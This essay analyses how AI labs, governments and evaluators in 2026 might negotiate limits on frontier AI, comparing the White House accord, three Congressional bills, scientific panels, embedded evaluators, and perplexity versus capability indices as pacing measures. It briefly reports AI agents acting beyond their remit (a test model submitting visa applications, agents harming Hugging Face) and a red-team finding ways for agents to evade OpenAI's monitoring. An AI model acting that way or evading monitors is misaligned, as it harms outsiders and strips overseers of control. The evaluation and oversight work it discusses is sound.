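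The accord may have slightly more legal force than Trump's phrase suggests. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that falsely claimed to have held an audit might face a case. That power would not cover a company that was honest about its decision to take a large risk. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

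### Whether a government that wants to win can be a broker

The Trump administration isn't neutral about the speed of AI development. It called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race", opposes new federal legislation on AI safety, and buys AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It may be fairly neutral among American labs, but it has a stake in the American industry staying ahead of China's.

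Such a government can still do some of a broker's work. Kydd's model suggests that a company will believe a warning from someone who shares its interests. In October, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the task force's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports or a failure to take responsibility. The companies would find it hard to dismiss the warning as hostility to technology, because it came from people who want them to succeed.

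Bias causes more trouble when a broker has to vouch for someone's promises. The critics need to know whether the labs are keeping their promises, and a task force that wants American labs to stay ahead has a reason to say they are complying, even if it isn't sure. The critics would have more reason to believe an auditor who published the results, but the accord's deadlines don't mention publication.

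Unlike most mediators, the government can also change what happens if nobody agrees. It did so informally when it intervened over the releases by Anthropic and OpenAI. A threat to intervene again could win concessions that no private mediator could get. But those concessions might not last once officials stop paying attention, as happened with many of the mediated agreements that Beardsley studied.

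The task force's study defers the dispute. It has a subject and a deadline, but officials haven't announced which findings would lead to stricter rules, and the labs haven't accepted any limit on development in the meantime. An inconclusive study would therefore favour the pro-speed side. Sacks treated the dispute as over when the companies signed the accord, and he now has a seat on the body that will decide whether to do more.

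### Capture, delay and the slowness of law

Critics make two main charges against the accord and the planned authority. The first is Gomez's charge of capture, that the companies will run the system for their own benefit. The second is delay, because a voluntary system could give politicians an excuse to put off a law. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between labs can reduce the harm. Senator Adam Schiff of California (2026) makes a similar argument in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, writing that Congress let social media companies regulate themselves and that this failed. Li also reports that someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum thinks companies and policymakers sometimes create a new body mainly to respond to public worry.

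If the authority's tests were strict, Gomez would have more reason to fear being shut out, but Pascal's charge that the tests are empty would be weaker. Both critics would be right if the founders applied strict standards to newcomers and lenient ones to themselves. The rules would help show whether this had happened. If a founding lab had failed a test and its model had been delayed as a result, that would be good evidence against capture.

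Defenders reply that legislation is too slow for a technology that changes every few months. The companies had 93 days after signing the accord to hire auditors. Congress had been arguing about frontier AI for years without passing a comprehensive law, and Europe's standards for high-risk AI were still incomplete more than three years after the Commission asked for them. An industry body can also try tests and drop the bad ones before a law makes them permanent.

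This is a good argument for starting with voluntary standards but a weaker one for stopping there, because some of the people who favour them are also slowing the law down. Trump opposes legislation, and Zuckerberg and Huang helped to stall even an executive order. Industry bodies aren't always quick either. The three labs hoped to launch their authority five or six months after Hassabis proposed one, and it would still have to write its standards after that.

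Within ten weeks of the accord's signing, members of Congress had proposed stronger bills than any before it, which is some evidence against the charge that the accord delays legislation. The charge would be more convincing if the companies began to cite the accord as a reason to vote against those bills.

### The bills that would let a regulator say no

Three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress or in draft by early December 2026. Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, had revised her FRONTIER Act. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released a draft of the SAFE AI Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares them with the accord.

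| | White House accord | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the models or controls | Auditor hired by the company | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Safety standards | Each company's own | No binding federal standards | Regulator must approve a model before release | Set by the government |
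| Power to block a model | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on pace | None | No direct limits | No direct limits | Regulator may require them |
| Backing | Six companies and the White House | Democrat | Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one that deals directly with pacing. Under the bill, CAISI could require a company to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", limit what it puts into developing new models, or maintain enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. Bounding capability growth would first require agreement on how to measure capabilities, which the labs dispute. The bill would also make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to outsiders, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. Rep. Sara Jacobs defends this approach by saying that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara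 Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Schiff's MONITOR Act would change the default more sharply, because a model would stay unreleased until the regulator approved it. Under a law that only let officials block models, a company could release its model unless someone acted in time. Under the MONITOR Act, a slow decision would hurt the company, which would give the pro-caution side an advantage in talks, much like the one advertisers had while Do Not Track was under discussion. The Act could also delay harmless or beneficial models if the regulator had too few staff.

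None of the bills sets how much risk is acceptable. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, but people who disagree about AI would disagree about which releases qualify. A secretary who wanted above all to beat China might never use the power, while a more cautious one might use it often. Congress would have settled which official decides, and the two sides would then fight over who becomes secretary and how they use the power.

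Defenders of voluntary standards are right that much of the SAFE AI Act would be slow. Most of it would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in March 2027, companies could wait until September 2028 to comply. But the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models. This power is the hardest for an industry body to copy, since a lab can leave a voluntary body when it receives an order it doesn't like.

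The bargaining over preemption had also moved a long way by December, when none of the three bills overrode stronger state laws. In June Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, had drafted a broader bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Their original FRONTIER Act, from July, would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, auditing and incident reports for frontier AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that this override had no end date and would begin at once, while the federal system of private verifiers took years to set up. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a Senate draft in September still combined a power to block models with an override of state laws.

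That is a large gain for the pro-caution side, but it may have lost votes. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, and Maloy was the only Republican behind any of the three bills. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump could veto a bill, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Trump's supporters in Congress may therefore ask for preemption again in return for their votes.

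Even a bill that never passes could affect the voluntary system, because a company worried about the bill may accept a strict auditor now to try to show that no law is needed. If the bills fail, the companies will still choose their own auditors.

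## Evaluators and scientific panels as neutral fact-finders

An auditor chosen by an AI company may get everything right and still fail to convince the company's critics. Negotiation researchers recommend joint fact-finding, in which the two sides choose the experts together. Ehrmann and Stinson (1999) describe the process in a chapter of *The Consensus Building Handbook*. The sides first agree on what they need to find out, then on who will investigate, what method to use and how to handle uncertainty. The experts report to both sides at once, before the sides negotiate over what to do.

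Both sides should agree on the method before they see the result, because every method has weaknesses and people notice them more readily when they dislike the result. Suppose a lab and its critics want to know whether a model helps novices make a dangerous virus. A trial with 20 novices could easily miss a modest effect that a trial with 400 would detect. If the smaller trial finds nothing, the critics will say it was too small, and they may be right. That would be harder to argue if they had accepted 20 in advance, so agreeing beforehand gives them a reason to insist on a larger trial.

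Fisher and Ury describe a successful example in *Getting to Yes* (1981). During United Nations talks on the law of the sea, governments disagreed about what companies should pay to mine the deep seabed. India, speaking for developing countries, proposed an initial fee of $60 million per site, and the United States proposed none. Both came to trust an economic model built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which showed that companies would owe the fee five years before a mine earned anything. A company that needed a 15% annual return would have to earn about $121 million to cover it. India's representative agreed to reconsider. The Americans, who had relied mostly on mining companies for information, learned that the companies could afford some initial fee.

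The model could not settle who should control the seabed. In 1982 the Reagan administration refused to sign the treaty because it objected to the rules on seabed mining, including the powers they gave an international authority.

In the AI dispute, joint fact-finding could establish what a group of agents did during an attack, or whether a lab's safeguards stop a known method of misuse. It is less promising for estimating the chance of extinction, since two months of moderated debate did little to change the views of the forecasters Rosenberg and colleagues studied. It also requires both sides to want an answer, and a company may not want one if it can keep developing AI while the question remains open.

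### Two scientific panels

Governments have set up two international panels to review the science of AI. Governments also chose the members and topics, so neither panel is a joint fact-finding effort between the pro-speed and pro-caution sides.

The older one produces the International AI Safety Report, which governments requested at a summit in Britain in November 2023. The British government appointed Bengio as chair, and its AI Security Institute provides the staff. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026. About 30 governments and international organisations nominated advisers who commented on the drafts, but Bengio and the writers decided what to print. Where researchers disagree, for example about how likely people are to lose control of AI, the writers describe the disagreement instead of voting or averaging the answers.

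The United Nations General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The secretary-general, António Guterres, selected 40 people from more than 2,600 applicants, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. They serve as individuals rather than government representatives, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Assembly asked for an annual report, the first due at a July 2026 meeting in Geneva. Its resolution covers who may join the panel in much more detail than how members should record their disagreements.

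The Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, and the UN panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". This makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to accept the same account of the evidence. They still face what the Safety Report calls the evidence dilemma. Acting early may impose rules that turn out to be unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence may leave people unprotected. Scientists can estimate how likely each mistake is, but they can't settle which is worse by studying the evidence.

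The rule against recommendations has not been enough to keep the United States' support. It nominated an adviser for the first full edition of the Safety Report but did not back the second. The General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the UN panel, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Both panels therefore lack the support of the government with the most power over frontier labs.

Closer government involvement might have helped, but it could also have weakened the text. Governments approve the main summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line, which makes the summaries hard for them to disown later, but any government can hold out for weaker wording. The Safety Report avoided that pressure by leaving the final say to its writers, which also gave governments less reason to feel bound by the result.

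People who favor faster AI development and distrust Bengio can still check the report's sources, since it relies mainly on published research. For the same reason, the panel can't find out much that a lab prefers to keep secret, such as how its unreleased models behave. Learning that requires access inside the lab.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

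*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in mid-November, announced agreements with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining models; and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

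METR's access at Anthropic is the stronger safeguard against a company that wants to hide something. An evaluator who can browse a company's records may find a problem nobody thought to ask about, whereas an assessor with an agreed scope may never see it. For example, if the scope covers how a company monitors its agents but not how it trains them, an honest report could still leave out the main danger. OpenAI's use of four organisations partly offsets this because they have different skills and one may notice what another misses, but only if their scopes overlap or together cover what matters.

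Outsiders can't easily judge whether a redaction is justified. A company has good reasons to remove a password or a description of an unfixed security flaw. But if an evaluator wrote that agents had escaped from a test 14 times, and the company removed the number as confidential, readers could not tell whether the fault was rare or routine. The word "narrow" in Anthropic's terms offers some protection. It would help more if evaluators could always state publicly that a redaction had changed the meaning of their report.

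Delaying an evaluator's report can do as much damage as redacting it. If a company releases a model in March and the report comes out in June, customers will use the model for three months before learning what the evaluator found. OpenAI has the right to request a delay but not to impose one, though an evaluator who hopes to be invited back may find the request hard to refuse.

METR's stated policy has been to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Other assessors have commercial interests. Apollo offers a monitoring product called Watcher. In 2025, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic took a stake in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors. That stake might make Goodfire more willing to criticise OpenAI, but it would also give OpenAI a reason to dismiss the criticism.

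Staff at these organisations also work closely with the people they assess. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a paper on how training shapes a model's behaviour, has co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic. Evaluators learn how the labs work through such collaboration, but it could also make them reluctant to embarrass colleagues.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. Bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't remove them, whereas METR has no such protection. But METR can publish its findings, while bank examiners' reports are confidential. Even with legal protection, examiners may grow too close to the banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. One person he interviewed had seen examiners begin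 to take the bank's side within three weeks.

The best evidence of evaluators' independence so far is a report METR published in October 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, whose findings were probably unwelcome to OpenAI. In three weeks of testing, one researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. They also discovered that OpenAI had not been monitoring one whole category of training runs, which led the company to extend its monitoring to those runs for its most capable models. However, OpenAI had invited the researchers and could have chosen not to.

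These evaluators should be more convincing than the auditors that companies promised the White House they would hire by 31 December, because those auditors have no guaranteed right to publish. But the critics did not help choose METR or its questions, as they would have in joint fact-finding. A company could fix this easily by letting its critics name one of the evaluators and add a few questions to the scope. Both companies can also decline to renew their agreements, which would be harder to fix. Working with both gives METR some protection, because a company that dropped METR while its main rival kept it would have to explain why.

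### A proposed yardstick for pacing

Evaluators need to know what to measure, as well as having access. In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for mandatory safety standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, as Mink reports in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*. On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that labs should compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's figures, though they would show competitors where the company stood.

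Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. Developers build a language model in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, to teach it to solve problems and follow instructions. Perplexity measures only the result of pretraining.

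If a model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Developers average this loss over text the model has not seen, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that average. Lower is better for both measures. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 37% would have a loss of about 0.99. OpenAI's figure for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, is roughly the same, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). At 47%, the loss would be about 0.76. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about that level.

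In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed on 30 November that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough.

Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's loss curve in return and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool. But he argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it ignores reinforcement learning.

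### How the measure decides who has to stop

Kaplan supported this with figures for several older OpenAI models. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) lists these figures alongside the models' scores on Anthropic's index of general capability. The last two columns of the table apply two hypothetical limits, one forbidding any model with a loss below 0.89 and the other forbidding any model that scores above 140 on the index.

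| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index | Loss limit of 0.89 | Index limit of 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Forbidden | Allowed |

The loss limit forbids only GPT-4.5, and the index limit forbids only o1 and o3. If one lab had built GPT-4.5 and another had built o3, each could sincerely support a limit on AI while proposing the measure that would block its rival's model. Anthropic has also gained much from the second stage of training. Three successive versions of its Claude Sonnet model had almost the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.

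This doesn't mean that OpenAI chose perplexity to protect itself. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, but has improved greatly since. A loss limit would have barely affected OpenAI during that period, but a strict one now could stop its next model.

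Every measure under discussion has some tie to a company it might constrain. Anthropic adapted its index from one by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal benchmarks, so outsiders can't compare its scores with the public ones. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that Google DeepMind funded the work behind the original index and that DeepMind researchers helped carry it out.

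The labs also can't compare their loss figures directly, because each tests its models on its own private code. Suppose two labs have equally good models, but one lab's code is more repetitive and so easier to predict. Its model might have a loss of 0.72 while the other's has a loss of 0.80, and a common limit of 0.75 would stop only the first. The labs can compare how fast their losses are improving, but a limit on improvement would let whichever lab was ahead keep its lead.

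A neutral evaluator working inside both labs could help with this by testing each model on the same secret collection of text. The evaluator would measure loss per character so that different ways of dividing words into tokens didn't affect the score. As in joint fact-finding, the labs would have to agree on the text and the method before seeing the results. The Rupture Brief notes that Kaplan mentions embedded evaluators as an outside check, while neither of OpenAI's essays proposes one.

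Better testing would not stop labs from working around the limit. Kaplan warns that a lab could change its training so that the loss looked worse without making the model weaker, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Labs could also focus more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic has evidence that faulty exercises at this stage of training contributed to some of the recent incidents. Labs could also spend the time looking for better ways to train models, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

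These are good objections to using perplexity alone, but they don't show that a limit on it would be useless. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* argues that reinforcement learning gains little from the computing power it uses. If so, a lab that had to rely on reinforcement learning would still progress more slowly. Whether the lab would also be in more danger is a factual question. Apollo's researchers wrote a paper with staff from both labs that offers a way to measure which training pressures make bad behaviour more common. Their paper is closer to joint fact-finding than anything in the public exchange between Pachocki and Kaplan.

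Kaplan would add three measures to loss: a model's general capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Using several measures makes the limit harder to get around, but the labs would have to agree on how to combine them. If a model had to stay within every limit, each lab would worry about the one it was closest to. If the labs used an average, a model that was very good at evading monitoring might pass because it scored low on another measure.

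Amodei's proposal depends less on a capability score. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) describes it as a wait of 60 to 90 days before labs use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The wait would still burden labs more if they train such models more often. Under a 60-day rule, a lab that trains one every 90 days couldn't use its newest model for this purpose two-thirds of the time, compared with about a sixth of the time for a lab that trains one a year. Someone would also have to decide which models are "much more capable", which again raises the problem of measuring capability.

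### Why an agreed number would not settle the limit

Even if the labs solved all of this and agreed on one trustworthy measure, they would still have to choose a limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it or what would happen if one didn't. They leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls their proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if the labs later agree on a limit, but until they do, the proposal doesn't restrict anybody.

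A model that scores higher than another on a test is probably more capable, but *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that scores can't show how much more capable it is. A small improvement on a test may be a huge improvement in practice, so a fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.74 isn't necessarily half as dangerous as a fall from 0.76 to 0.72.

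Even a reliable forecast of the danger would not settle the choice. If a panel that everyone trusted put the chance of catastrophe at 0.5% for a loss of 0.74, 2% for 0.70 and 6% for 0.66, two people could accept every figure and still disagree about how much risk to take. Someone who counts only people alive now, as Bostrom's calculation does, might accept 6%, while someone who gives future generations equal weight might accept only 0.5%.

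OpenAI's plan ties the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do. Even with this seemingly more objective test, the labs would have to decide how good the monitoring must be. If a company's agents attempt something seriously harmful 1,000 times a year, a monitor that catches 99% of the attempts will miss ten, and one that catches 99.9% will miss one. METR could measure the percentage, but it could not determine by testing whether ten missed attempts a year are too many. If nobody else has the authority to decide that, each lab will decide for itself when it may pass the limit.
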